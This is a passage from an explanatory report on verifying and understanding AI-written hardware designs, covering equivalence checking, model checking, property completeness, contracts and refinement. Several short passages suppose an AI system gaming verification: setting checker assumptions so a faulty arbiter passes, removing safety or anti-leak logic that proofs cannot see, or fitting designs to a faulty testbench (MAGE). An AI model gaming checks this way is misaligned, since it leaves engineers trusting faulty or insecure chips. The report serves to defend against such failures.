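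An AI system could still undermine a conventional checker through its settings. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that the two companies are planning a model that will operate chip-design tools itself. Suppose such a model set the checker to assume that the two clients never request at the same time. The checker would then accept an arbiter that grants every request, with `g0 = r0` and `g1 = r1`, as equivalent to the original. In use, that arbiter would give both clients the memory at once whenever they requested it together. Engineers should therefore read the assumptions behind the proof, even if they read no other part of the rewrite.

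### What an equivalence proof leaves out

A new design has no earlier version to compare it with, but some blocks can be compared with a software model instead. Arm has proved that floating-point operations in four generations of its processors match a model in C and C++, according to *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*. *FormalRTL* (2026) applies the idea to RTL that AI agents write from a software model. When the RTL and the model differ, a checker returns an input that exposes the difference, and the agents revise the RTL until no differences remain. The method has worked on designs of more than 1,000 lines, although the circuits were typically larger and slower than those designed by human engineers.

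A software model is less useful when the hardware only approximates it, as the accelerator VerTQ does. An exact comparison would fail on any small difference, so engineers would have to decide how much error to allow and prove that the circuit stays within that limit.

The reference may also be wrong. An equivalent rewrite reproduces every bug in the original, and a rewrite that fixes one fails the check. *Verify the Verifier* compared documentation with reference RTL and found several contradictions. If the RTL was at fault in any of them, a rewrite proven equivalent to it would have the same fault.

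The same limit applies when a tool writes the readable version from an existing circuit. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, each agent receives a small piece of a netlist and writes compact RTL for it. A checker proves that each piece is equivalent to the original, and the system keeps the original gates wherever an agent fails. This could give engineers RTL to read when they have only gates. But the RTL would reproduce any mistakes in the circuit, and the proof doesn't guarantee that people will find it easy to follow.

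Equivalence proofs also cover only a circuit's logic. Two equivalent circuits can differ in speed and power consumption, which engineers have to check with other tools. In *CktFormalizer* (2026), a study of language models that design circuits with the help of Lean, one design optimized for area still missed its timing requirement by 0.37 nanoseconds. Engineers can find such a problem in a timing report without understanding the logic.

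Other losses don't appear in the usual reports. A safety-critical chip may store `last` in two registers and raise an alarm if radiation flips one of them. Without faults, the two registers always agree, so an AI system could remove the second register and the alarm, and the proof would still succeed. An encryption circuit may mix random bits into its calculations so that an attacker can't work out the key from its power consumption. If an AI system cancels them out to save gates, the outputs stay the same but the key may leak. To prevent either change, somebody has to know why the apparently redundant logic is there and set the tools to preserve it.

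## Proving stated properties, and the behaviour that no property mentions

When a new design has no trusted version to compare it with, engineers can list what they need from the circuit as properties and have a tool prove each one. They then have to understand the list, which can be far shorter than the implementation.

### Two properties of the arbiter

Most people would want at least two things from the arbiter:

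- It never grants the memory to both clients at once.
- A client that keeps requesting gets the memory in the same cycle or the next.

In SystemVerilog, engineers write these properties as assertions, where `|=>` means "then, in the next cycle":

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) ~(g0 & g1));
assert property (@(posedge clk) ~reset & r0 & ~g0 |=> ~r0 | g0);
assert property (@(posedge clk) ~reset & r1 & ~g1 |=> ~r1 | g1);
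```

The second line covers client 0. If the client requests the memory and doesn't get it, then in the next cycle it either has stopped requesting or has the grant. The third line is the same for client 1.

Both properties are easy to prove by hand. Both grants can be on only if both clients are requesting. In that case, `g0` is on only if `last` is 1, and `g1` is on only if `last` is 0. Since `last` cannot be both, the arbiter never gives two grants at once.

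For the other property, suppose client 0 requests and gets no grant. This happens only when client 1 is also requesting and `last` is 0. Client 1 therefore gets the grant, and `last` becomes 1 at the next clock tick. If client 0 is still requesting, it now gets the memory whatever client 1 does. The same argument works for client 1 with the values swapped, unless a reset sets `last` back to 1 and makes client 1 lose again. The condition `~reset` excludes that case.

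An engineer now knows, without having to read the RTL used in the proof, that the arbiter won't make client 0's display flicker in normal operation.

### Model checking, bounded search and induction

Model checking automates such proofs. The simplest kind of model checker starts from the reset state, finds every state the circuit can reach in one cycle, then every state reachable from those, and so on until no new states appear. If the property holds in all of them, the tool has proved it. Otherwise, it returns the path to the violation as a counterexample. The arbiter has only two states, but a circuit with 300 flip-flops can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools can describe large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them, but many designs are still too big to check.

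Bounded model checking limits the search to *k* cycles. The tool makes one copy of the circuit's logic for each cycle and gives a SAT solver the formula

*T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) and *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) and … and *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) and not *p*,

where *T*(*s*, *s*′) means that the circuit can go from state *s* to state *s*′ in one cycle, and *p* is the property. If *s*₀ is the reset state, any solution is a real bug. But if there is no solution, the tool has only ruled out violations within *k* cycles. The faulty arbiter with the 16-bit counter would pass any search that stopped before the counter wrapped round.

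In *Estimating Functional Coverage in Bounded Model Checking*, Große, Kühne and Drechsler describe a version in which *s*₀ can be any state. If the solver finds no violation, the property holds however long the circuit runs. This method can prove both arbiter properties, because the hand proofs assumed nothing about how the arbiter got into its current state. However, the solver may start in a state the circuit can never reach and raise a false alarm.

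For example, suppose an AI-written design uses two flip-flops, `t0` and `t1`, to store whose turn it is. Client 0 wins a tie if `t0` is on, and client 1 wins if `t1` is on. Reset turns on only `t0`, and each grant turns on only the other client's flip-flop. A solver that can start from any state could start with both on and report two grants at once.

The remedy, as in equivalence checking, is to prove an invariant by induction, in this case that exactly one of `t0` and `t1` is on. The invariant holds after reset. It also holds after every later cycle, because a grant to either client leaves exactly one flip-flop on and a cycle without a grant changes neither. When the solver starts only from states that satisfy the invariant, it finds no violation. An engineer could instead tell the tool to assume the invariant without proving it, but if the circuit could turn on both flip-flops, that assumption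 would hide the bug.

Exhaustive search can find faults that are rare in operation. *Unleash the Power of Formal for Post Silicon Debugging* describes a deadlock that took up to 20 hours to appear on a manufactured chip. A formal tool found it in 73 seconds, using one property and some assumptions about the surroundings.

### A grant that nobody requested

Now suppose an AI system writes the line for `g0` like this:

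```
  assign g0 = ~r1 | (r0 & last);
```

The new line needs no more gates than the old one and gives the same result whenever at least one client requests the memory. But when neither does, client 0 gets a grant anyway.

Both properties still hold. While client 1 is requesting, client 0 can get a grant only if `r0` and `last` are both on, and in that case `g1` is off. A client can be refused only in a tie, and ties work as before. The tool would therefore report every property as proved.

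The extra grant could still do harm. The memory might carry out whatever command was on client 0's wires and overwrite data. The grant also sets `last` to 0, as if client 0 had used its turn, so client 1 wins the next tie even if client 1 was the last to use the memory.

An engineer can expose the fault by adding the property "no grant without a request". The tool then returns a one-cycle counterexample in which `r0` and `r1` are off and `g0` is on.

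Translating the written specification more carefully would not have been enough to expose the fault, because none of its three sentences covers a cycle with no requests. If the unrequested grant counts as a turn, the faulty arbiter satisfies all three.

Such gaps are common. The description of a divider, for instance, may define the quotient and remainder but omit what should happen when the divisor is zero. AI systems fill these gaps in different ways. Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, had a language model write ten designs from each of five short descriptions. Given the same inputs, the ten designs for each description behaved in four to nine different ways.

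### Properties that pass because nothing triggers them

Many properties have the form "if A happens, then B must follow". If A never happens, the property passes vacuously, whatever else the circuit does. For example, if the tool assumes that two clients never request the memory together, any arbiter satisfies "if both clients request, exactly one gets the memory".

Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, cite earlier experience that typically 20 percent of properties passed vacuously in the first formal runs on a new hardware design, and that every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of its environment. Tools detect vacuity by making part of a property harder to satisfy and checking whether the property still passes. If the "exactly one" property still passes after its conclusion is replaced with "false", the clients can never request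 together in the model.

Engineers can also use a cover property, which makes the tool search for a run in which a given event occurs. If no run contains a property's trigger, the proof of that property is empty. According to Verification Academy's *Minimizing Constraints to Debug Vacuous Proofs*, most design bugs that industrial model checking misses can be traced to a cover property that fails. When there are many assumptions, finding the one that caused the failure can be laborious.

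A vacuity check would not have found the unrequested grant. Clients do request the memory, so neither original property holds vacuously. The bug went unnoticed because the properties don't cover grants made without a request.

### Measuring what a list leaves open

A set of properties is complete if any two circuits that satisfy it behave identically, according to Bormann, in *Complete Functional Verification*. By this definition, even the three arbiter properties are incomplete. An arbiter that made a client wait one cycle when nobody else was requesting would satisfy them all. A complete list for the arbiter has to cover every combination of requests:

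- If nobody requests, there is no grant.
- If one client requests, only that client gets the memory, and it gets it immediately.
- If both request, only the client that did not have the last turn gets the memory.
- Client 0 wins the first tie after a reset.

These rules fix both outputs in every cycle after a reset. They are about as long as the RTL itself, though easier to read.

*A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) presents an analysis for finding forgotten cases from the properties alone, by looking for situations in which the list does not constrain an output. Since it needs no design, a team could run it before an AI system writes any RTL. Engineers can also mark the cases they leave open deliberately, so that the tool reports only the others.

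Große and colleagues' method does use the design. For each output, the tool adds a switch that can invert the output, then checks whether inverting it would violate any property. With only the original two arbiter properties, the tool could invert `g0` in an idle cycle without violating either. The method would therefore reveal the gap in the properties even if the arbiter were correct.

On a small processor, the method found gaps in four of seven modules. No property covered the carry bit after a logical operation, or the program counter after it reached the last address, 2047. The engineers added a property for the carry bit. They excluded the program counter case from the check because the specification made programmers responsible for avoiding it.

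*Generation Of A Complete Set Of Properties* (Goldberg, 2020) describes the opposite approach, in which a tool derives properties from the circuit and shows an engineer those that the specification does not imply. For the faulty arbiter, one of these would be "if nobody requests, client 0 gets the memory". The engineer either recognizes it as unwanted or adds it to the specification. The easiest properties to derive each describe the circuit's response to a single input, so covering a large circuit would take far too many. Broader properties can take exponentially long to compute.

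Bormann's method makes completeness easier to check by requiring each property to describe one operation, such as a bus transfer or a processor instruction. The property gives the starting state, the inputs, the outputs and the final state. A tool then checks that every final state has a next operation for every possible input, and that the properties determine every output. If both checks pass, it follows by induction that the properties determine the circuit's behaviour in runs of any length. If the arbiter's list omitted the idle cycle, the check on inputs would fail.

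Companies have used this method on processors, bus interfaces and memory controllers. Bormann estimates that an expert can verify 2,000 to 4,000 lines of RTL per month, and that becoming an expert may take two years. At the reading speed from Hewlett-Packard's inspection, an engineer working 150 hours a month could read 13,500 to 22,500 lines. Complete verification would therefore take about three to eleven times as long per line as reading, but it covers every input sequence that the assumptions allow, which no reader could do. The proof will not reveal a mistake that engineers make in both the properties and the RTL. AI systems may reduce the work considerably, since tools can check both the proofs and the completeness of the list of properties.

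### Searching for unwanted functions

An engineer can check for a wanted function by describing it and looking for it in the circuit, but an auditor cannot describe every unwanted function in advance. For example, the property "no grant without a request" is obvious once somebody has seen an arbiter issue an unrequested grant, but there are countless other things an arbiter should not do.

Proof still helps with auditing because it covers every input sequence. Tests would almost certainly miss the malicious arbiter's secret forty-cycle pattern, but an attempt to prove that no client waits more than one cycle would fail. The auditor could therefore catch the problem without suspecting such a pattern, as long as they had stated a property that the arbiter violates.

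A complete set of properties rules out any hidden function that changes the listed outputs. However, complete sets usually have exceptions, such as the program counter's last address. An attacker who knew about that exception could add a malicious function that runs only when the processor reaches that address, without violating any property. An auditor could therefore start with the cases that engineers deliberately leave open. The check would also miss changes to an unlisted output and secrets that leak through power consumption.

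As with reference models, an AI system that writes both the design and its properties can overlook the same case in both. Ball and Kupferman give a similar warning about human designers, who often write the specification themselves and have probably also overlooked any behaviour missing from it.

### Properties written by language models

If AI systems are to write the properties as well, engineers need to know how often those properties are right and how much they check. The most detailed results come from Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, who gave six language models the written specifications of 83 open-source designs. The models did not see the RTL. A tool then tried to prove their assertions on a trusted version of each design, and checked whether the proven ones caught bugs planted in 20 faulty versions. The results are averages over three runs:

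| Model | Valid assertions per design | Proven | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 22 (73%) | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 13 (65%) | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22 | 13 (59%) | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 21 (55%) | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 18 | 8 (44%) | 7% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 13 | 5 (38%) | 5% |

Some of the unproven assertions may be correct, because the tool sometimes ran out of time. The last column is more worrying, because even the best model's proven assertions caught only 12 percent of the planted bugs. Combining the assertions from three runs raised the best result only to 19 percent. These models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may do much better, but a large number of proven properties is weak evidence that a design is correct if nobody knows what they cover.

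Wu and colleagues also measured how much of each design the proofs depended on. In the best case, about 66 percent of the logic could influence the signals in the assertions, but the proofs used only 23 percent. The arbiter shows how this happens. All its logic can influence the two grants, but the proof that they are never on together does not use the block that updates `last`, so it would succeed whatever mistakes that block contained.

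An assertion can also look plausible but be wrong. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations (2026)* gives the example of RTL that sets `x` to `y` if `a` is on, and otherwise sets `x` to `z` if `b` is on. A model may write "if `b` is on, `x` becomes `z`", omitting the condition that `a` must be off. A proof attempt on the correct RTL would expose this mistake, but not a true assertion that is too weak, such as one allowing the arbiter's clients to wait three cycles. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, therefore compare each AI-written assertion with a trusted one and require the two to imply each other.

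New designs lack such references, so *SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) has a language model judge several times whether an assertion agrees with the written specification, and takes the majority answer. Voting reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a misreading that the model repeats each time.

Showing the model the RTL helps it find the right signals and timing, but *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* warns that the model's assertions may then reproduce the RTL's errors. A model shown the faulty arbiter could write the assertion "client 0 has the memory when nobody requests it", and the tool would prove it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more bugs in some designs when it had access to the faulty RTL, but far fewer in some of the larger ones, where it may have mistaken the faulty behaviour for the intended one.

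AI-written properties can also help before any RTL exists. Tan and colleagues had a language model turn each description into properties, translate them back into plain requirements and add these to the description. For the five tasks whose ten designs had behaved in four to nine different ways, this reduced the number of behaviours to between one and three. After one round of corrections based on counterexamples, all ten designs for each task behaved the same way and passed the benchmark's tests.

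The method was less successful on 38 tasks based on the OR1200 processor, where it raised the share of correct designs from 12 to 40 percent with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. About 11 percent of the properties the tools accepted for these tasks were never triggered. The added requirements are also the model's guesses about what people want. But an engineer can read "when the dividend is smaller than the divisor, the quotient is zero" and confirm or reject it, which is much easier than finding the same decision in RTL.

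### Understanding a large design through contracts

A complete list of properties for a whole chip would be too long for anyone to read. Engineers can instead give each module a contract, a formal statement of what the module guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. A tool proves that each module meets its guarantees when its assumptions hold.

For example, the display controller's contract could guarantee a steady picture, assuming that the controller never waits more than one cycle for the memory. The arbiter guarantees this to any client that keeps requesting, and the controller guarantees to hold its request until it is granted. A reviewer can conclude from the two contracts that the picture will be steady, without reading either module's RTL. If an AI system later rewrites the arbiter, engineers have to prove its contract again, but the proof for the display controller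 remains valid.

This approach is already used in industry. *Complete Formal Verification of a Family of Automotive DSPs* recommends it for complex designs, and Li and colleagues start from contracts when they generate RTL. Sreekaladevi and colleagues suggest that language models could help divide a design by proposing module boundaries and contracts, and could warn engineers about assumptions so strict that they hide real counterexamples.

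A block's guarantee can't be relied on if a neighbouring block doesn't meet its assumptions. Suppose engineers add the `hold` signal to the arbiter, so it can refuse client 0 for many cycles. The display controller's proof remains valid, but it now depends on a false assumption, and the picture may flicker. Somebody has to compare the contracts again after every such change.

Circular reasoning is harder to spot. Suppose module A guarantees that signal `x` is on if `y` is on, and module B guarantees that `y` is on if `x` is on. These guarantees don't prove that both signals are always on, because both could stay off if each module copies its input to its output. They would prove it if A stored `y` in a register that started at 1 and drove `x` from it. Each value of `x` would then depend on `y` in the previous cycle, and the proof would be an ordinary induction.

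Bormann therefore rules out loops of logic that contain no register. Each module's assumptions must also follow from its neighbours' guarantees, and a real circuit must be able to satisfy those assumptions. No circuit could satisfy the assumption that client 0 stops requesting one cycle before the arbiter would refuse it, because client 0 would have to respond to client 1's next request before client 1 makes it. Bao notes that existing rules for combining contracts cannot handle assumptions written as SystemVerilog assertions, and proposes a new rule that can.

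Even compatible contracts can describe a system that does nothing. Suppose a sender sends data one cycle after the receiver signals that it is ready, and the receiver gives that signal one cycle after data arrives. Both modules satisfy their contracts, but after a reset each waits for the other forever. A cover property for a single transfer would reveal the deadlock, because the tool would find no run containing a transfer.

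## Designs that record the reason for every line

A contract specifies what a module guarantees, but not why its RTL is written the way it is. Engineers could avoid working this out afterwards if each design choice were recorded when it was made. Refinement produces such a record by turning a specification into an implementation in small steps, each proved to preserve the requirements. Computer scientists developed it for software decades ago, but hardware designers rarely used it because a person had to guide every step. Li and colleagues used a language model to guide the steps instead.

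### From a contract to code

Their framework first has the model translate a natural-language description into a formal contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. Their running example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two positive numbers, initially stored in the 8-bit registers `a` and `b`. Under the description, the gcd of the two registers' values must never change, and once the values are equal, their common value is the result.

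A contract lists the signals that the module may change, followed by four conditions. The precondition describes the starting state. The during condition must hold for as long as the module runs. The postcondition describes the final state, and the environment condition states what the module may assume about its surroundings. In simplified notation, the gcd contract is

*a*, *b* : [*a* > 0 and *b* > 0, gcd(*a*, *b*) = gcd(*a*₀, *b*₀), false] | true,

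where *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the starting values. The postcondition is "false" because the circuit runs forever and has no final state. The environment condition is "true" because the circuit assumes nothing about its surroundings. The contract doesn't mention an algorithm.

The framework then replaces the contract with code, one piece at a time. Version *Q* refines version *P* if *P* permits every behaviour that *Q* permits, so a step can rule out behaviours but never add one. The steps follow 26 core laws and 11 further laws derived from them. Each law has a template with blanks for a design decision, a list of conditions that the decision must meet, and a fixed transformation of the program. The model fills in the blanks and Dafny tries to prove the conditions. If Dafny succeeds, a separate tool called the refinement engine applies the transformation, so the model never edits the program directly.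 If the derivation reaches a dead end, the engine goes back and tries another choice.

For the gcd circuit, the model chooses a single process instead of several parallel ones and proposes the invariant that both registers are positive and their gcd is unchanged. Dafny proves that this invariant holds at reset and implies the during condition. That leaves the much smaller task of ensuring that if the invariant holds at the start of a clock cycle, it also holds at the end.

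Euclid's method does this by subtracting the smaller number from the larger. Starting from 12 and 8, the registers hold 4 and 8 after one cycle, then 4 and 4. The record behind the finished RTL would look roughly like this:

| Line of RTL | Design decision | What Dafny has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `always_ff @(posedge clk)` | Use one process and the invariant above | The invariant holds at reset and implies the during condition |
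| `if (a > b) a <= a - b;` | If `a` is larger, subtract `b` from it | *a* − *b* is positive, and gcd(*a* − *b*, *b*) = gcd(*a*, *b*) |
| `else if (b > a) b <= b - a;` | If `b` is larger, subtract `a` from it | The same with the registers swapped |

If the model had proposed halving `a` instead, Dafny would have rejected the step. With 6 in `a` and 4 in the other register, halving `a` would change the gcd from 2 to 1.

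Finally, a rule-based program translates the result into SystemVerilog, Verilog or VHDL and keeps the link from each line to the statement it came from. A reviewer who wonders why a line contains a subtraction can look up the decision and the proof behind it.

### Pass rates, costs and failures

Li and colleagues tested an earlier version of the framework on the 156 small tasks of VerilogEval. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the contracts and plans, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the rest. A design counted as correct if it passed the tests and a human expert approved it. The framework had one attempt at each task, while Opus alone and VeriMaAS, a system of several AI agents, had ten.

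| Method | Attempts | Tasks solved | Average tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement framework | 1 | 144 (92%) | 61,800 | 221 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 136 (87%) | 6,900 | 53 seconds |
| VeriMaAS | 10 | 141 (90%) | 17,100 | Not comparable |

Tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, determine most of the cost. If the figure for Opus is for a single attempt, ten attempts cost about as much as one derivation.

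The current version performs about as well as other AI agents on three benchmarks. Every finished design comes with a proof that it satisfies its contract. That proof is now a better argument for refinement than a high pass rate, since Gemini 4 Argon solved nearly all the sound VerilogEval tasks on its own. The framework also can't raise its score by fitting a design to a faulty testbench, as MAGE did.

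The 12 failures of the earlier version show what such a proof does not settle. In three, the description was ambiguous and the framework's design followed a different interpretation from the benchmark's. In eight, the design had different timing or a different reset state from the reference. Li and colleagues consider these eight designs' behaviour correct, but such differences can matter to a user. For example, if the arbiter's `last` started at 0 instead of 1, client 1 would win the first tie. In the last failure, the design strategy violated a requirement unrelated to function.

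A derivation took 7.1 steps on average, and only 2.6 percent of steps reached a dead end. Time and token use grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so Li and colleagues expect the method to scale to complex designs. But the VerilogEval tasks are far smaller than a processor, so they provide little evidence that it will.

### Whether the contract matches the request

The proofs take the contract as given, so they cannot show that it matches what the user wanted. Dafny checks that the contract is well formed, and a language model checks whether it agrees with the description, but the model's check can be wrong in the same way as the contract.

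The gcd contract doesn't require the two registers to eventually become equal. A circuit that never changes either register satisfies the contract, because their gcd stays the same, but it never produces a result unless the two numbers were equal at the start. Li and colleagues left this requirement out to keep the example short. They proved it separately, using a quantity that shrinks every cycle until the registers match. The sum of the registers is one such quantity. A user who had only the contract would need to notice that the requirement was missing.

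*Intent Formalization* (2026) treats this translation from informal wishes to checkable specifications as a separate research problem. An engineer can review the contract, but someone who can read a formal statement may still misjudge it. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about temporal logic, warns that if people misunderstand a property they have written, the tool will apply it anyway.

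In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) measured how well people judge specifications. They showed 62 people formal rules for robots in a game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The participants could answer that the rules worked, that no plan could satisfy them, or that some permitted plan could lose. They were right 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. They tended to approve the rules, so they did well on valid ones but usually missed the ones that allowed a loss. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

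Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Translating the symbols into indented English, or drawing the rules as a decision tree, made no significant difference. Most participants were not experts, and judging a robot's possible routes is a different task from reviewing a hardware contract, so the 45 percent figure is weak evidence of how verification engineers would do. The tendency to approve is more worrying, because a reviewer's main job is to find wrong contracts. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports similar weaknesses among programmers.

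People may still like such specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C programs rated AI-written specifications about as highly as trusted ones, both for helping them understand the program and for capturing what it should do. These ratings are opinions, and the students did not have to find an error or predict what a program would do.

The framework's guarantee also depends on the laws being sound and on Dafny and the program that writes the final RTL working correctly. Many designs share these components, so engineers can test them thoroughly once, but each new contract needs its own review.

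### Logs of small rewrites

Refinement suits new designs, but for RTL that already exists, a tool can record each change as it optimizes the code. *ROVER* (Coward, Drane and Constantinides, 2024) describes such a tool for arithmetic circuits, with rewrite rules inspired by designers at Intel. For example, one rule replaces *x* + *x* with 2 × *x*, and another lets two alternative calculations share one multiplier.

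Many rules are valid only under certain conditions. In ordinary arithmetic, (*A* + *B*) + *C* always equals *A* + (*B* + *C*), but this can fail in a circuit that stores *A* + *B* in too few bits. Eight bits, for example, can hold numbers only up to 255. If *A* is 200, *B* is 100 and *C* is 10, the circuit stores *A* + *B* as 44 instead of 300, and the final result is 54 instead of 310. ROVER finds the conditions under which a rule is safe by testing it on all combinations of small bit widths, then applies the same conditions to larger widths on the assumption that they still hold. A later check catches any mistake this causes.

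The order of the rewrites also matters, because some savings become possible only after a step that makes the circuit larger. ROVER therefore keeps all the equivalent versions it finds in a compact structure called an e-graph, and at the end selects the version with the smallest estimated area. It then extracts a sequence of single rewrites that leads from the original to the selected version, and a commercial equivalence checker proves that each rewrite preserves the circuit's function.

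The best result was a circuit 63 percent smaller than the original at the same speed, although two circuits that multiply by constants were 40 percent larger. For two of the nine test designs, the checker could not prove the original and final versions equivalent even after several hours, but it needed only seconds when given the chain of small steps.

The same kind of log could help engineers catch a later mistake in the rewritten arbiter, whose `last` register follows the requests instead of the grants. That rewrite is valid only because of how the grants depend on the requests. If an engineer added `hold` to the original RTL and replayed the log, the check on the `last` rewrite would fail, revealing that the register would no longer record turns correctly.

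Logs can be too long to read. Flatt, Coward and colleagues (2022), in *Small Proofs from Congruence Closure*, measured logs for six circuits that Intel had tested and found that they ranged from 14 to 4,402 steps. A method for finding shorter logs reduced the range to between 13 and 202 steps, and cut the time to check one design from 4.7 hours to 2.3. At one minute per step, a person would need more than three hours to read 202 steps and about 73 hours to read 4,402. These were single arithmetic circuits, and ROVER's test designs started with only 12 to 107 nodes in its graph, so a log can easily be longer than the circuit it explains.

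Language models could help choose the rewrites while fixed rules keep them correct. *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models* (2025) describes this combination for software, where one existing tool often applies hundreds of rules to a program. If a model suggested a few intermediate versions to aim for, these might also give readers a useful outline, and the checker would verify the small steps between them.

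### Planning the modules before writing code

A reader new to a large design needs an overview before the history of any line. In *VeriGraphi* (Islam, Tabassum and Zheng, 2026), AI agents create this overview before writing any code. They summarize the specification section by section, divide the design into modules, and record each module's purpose, ports and connections in a graph. Each module has references to the specification's relevant sections and figures. Other agents then write pseudocode and RTL for one module at a time, starting with modules that contain no others, and use the graph to connect them.

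The agents worked from a 238-page manual to design a basic RISC-V processor, and running the models cost about 74 cents. The processor passed all 183 tests. No module needed more than two human corrections, while the maximum was six in a digital signature design and eight in an encryption design. An engineer could use the graph to find the register file, see what it connects to and open the section of the manual that describes it.

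One of the processor's modules is called `VLIWSupport`. VLIW, or "very long instruction word", is a style of processor in which one instruction contains several operations to run at once. The basic RISC-V instruction set does not need it, and the agents may have taken it from a passage about possible extensions. An auditing agent had checked that each module's description was complete, agreed with the specification and was ready for coding, but a module can meet all these criteria without being needed. The graph at least makes `VLIWSupport` easy to spot, because an engineer can read ten module names in a few seconds.

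Unlike the steps of a refinement, the graph comes with no proof that the RTL does what the plan says. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* ties the RTL more closely to the plan. A model turns the description into a detailed plan of signal conditions, register updates and outputs. After an audit, another step translates the plan into RTL without seeing the original description, and automatic checks reject code that departs from the required structure. A reader can therefore match the RTL to the plan almost line by line. But if the plan misstates the description, the translation step can't detect the error.

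### When a traceable design is still hard to understand

None of these projects reports a trial in which engineers used the records to review or change a design. Li and colleagues call their method human-interpretable, but their evidence is that every line is linked to a decision. Similarly, in the literature on formal specifications, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, but none had tested the claim on anyone except the authors.

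The records mainly explain why a step was allowed, but a maintainer often wants to know why somebody chose it. Every subtraction in the gcd circuit is provably correct, but if the registers start at 255 and 1, the circuit needs 254 cycles to finish. A version that used remainders would need only one division, but it would require a divider, which is much larger than a subtractor. Subtraction may be the right choice for a small circuit that has plenty of time and a terrible one for a fast processor, but the proof is the same in both cases.

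ROVER's log has a similar limit. It proves that the final circuit equals the original, but the reason for choosing that circuit is its estimated area. Coward and colleagues found that changes with no effect on function, such as renaming a variable, could alter the area after synthesis by up to 15 percent. A maintainer could spend hours looking for the purpose of a structure that saved less area than such a change might. Signal names help only partly, because ROVER keeps an original name only if the signal's value still appears in the final circuit.

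A proof can also show that a step is valid without explaining why the model chose it. When the framework of Li and colleagues chooses a reset state, it has to prove that the state satisfies the precondition. If the arbiter's contract did not mention the first tie, both 0 and 1 would be acceptable for `last`. The record would show only that the model chose 1 and Dafny accepted it, so an engineer would still not know why client 0 goes first.

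The earlier version of the framework also produced a design plan with limits on resources and timing. This comes closer to explaining such choices, but Dafny does not prove that the plan's reasons are the real ones. Making a reason a requirement preserves it more reliably. If the contract included the requirement that client 0 must win the first tie because it loads the start-up code, the reset value would trace back to that requirement, and Dafny would reject any later change that broke it. The model cannot supply such a reason unless someone tells it what the clients are for.

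## AI-written explanations of hardware and how to test them

Few designs come with a record of every decision, and engineers sometimes inherit RTL or a netlist with no documentation. They can ask an AI system to read the circuit and explain it. This takes minutes and works on any design, regardless of who or what wrote it, but the explanation may be wrong.

### Kinds of explanation

An AI system can explain a circuit in several forms. For the arbiter, a summary might be "shares a memory between two clients and alternates when both request it". A comment would explain a single line or block, such as the one that updates `last`. A specification would list the inputs and outputs and describe the behaviour in enough detail for an engineer to recreate the circuit. It would state, for example, that grants appear in the same cycle as requests and that client 0 wins the first tie. Baartmans and colleagues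 also include answers to questions, such as which control signals make a matrix multiplier wait for its data.

A specification should leave out details that could differ in another correct design. *SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such a specification with narration, in which a model describes the code itself, for example by noting that an `assign` statement connects two signals. Narration can be accurate and still add nothing that readers could not see in the code.

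### Scoring explanations

In *Assessing Large Language Models in Generating RTL Design Specifications*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had eight models write specifications from the reference RTL in two RTL-writing benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, which includes larger designs. They scored each model's specification for each circuit in several ways.

Some of the scores measured how many words and phrases the specification shared with the benchmark's own description. For another, a language model compared the two texts on five aspects: design intent, inputs and outputs, logic, behaviour over clock cycles, and the flow of data and control. It rated each aspect from 0 to 1, and the final score was the average.

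The reconstruction score is the share of new specifications from which GPT-5-Codex wrote RTL that passed the benchmark's original tests. The model received only the specification and had one attempt at each. The score did not involve comparing texts.

The scores disagreed about how much the instructions mattered. These are the results when GPT-5-Codex also wrote the specifications:

| Instructions to the model | VerilogEval: judge's score | VerilogEval: rebuilt | RTLLM: judge's score | RTLLM: rebuilt |
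|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the code in a few sentences | 94.3% | 76.3% | 95.8% | 42% |
| Also list all inputs, outputs and widths | 94.2% | 89.1% | 95.2% | 72% |
| Analyse step by step, fill in a template, check the result | 94.1% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 76% |

Better instructions raised the reconstruction score by 22 points on one benchmark and 34 on the other, while the judge's score fell slightly on both. Across individual specifications, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.28. Counting shared words was an even worse test. On RTLLM, GPT-5-Codex had the lowest overlap by one common measure, although its specifications were among the best for rebuilding circuits.

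The judge gave a high score to one specification that contradicted itself. The circuit was an eight-bit register with an asynchronous reset, which clears the register immediately instead of waiting for the next clock tick. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the reset was synchronized with the clock and also that it took effect immediately. A judge asked for a single overall score gave the text 0.9. The five-aspect score was 0.92, although its 0.7 for clock behaviour pointed to the problem. The register rebuilt from the text waited for the clock and failed the tests.

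### Rebuilding larger circuits and correcting explanations

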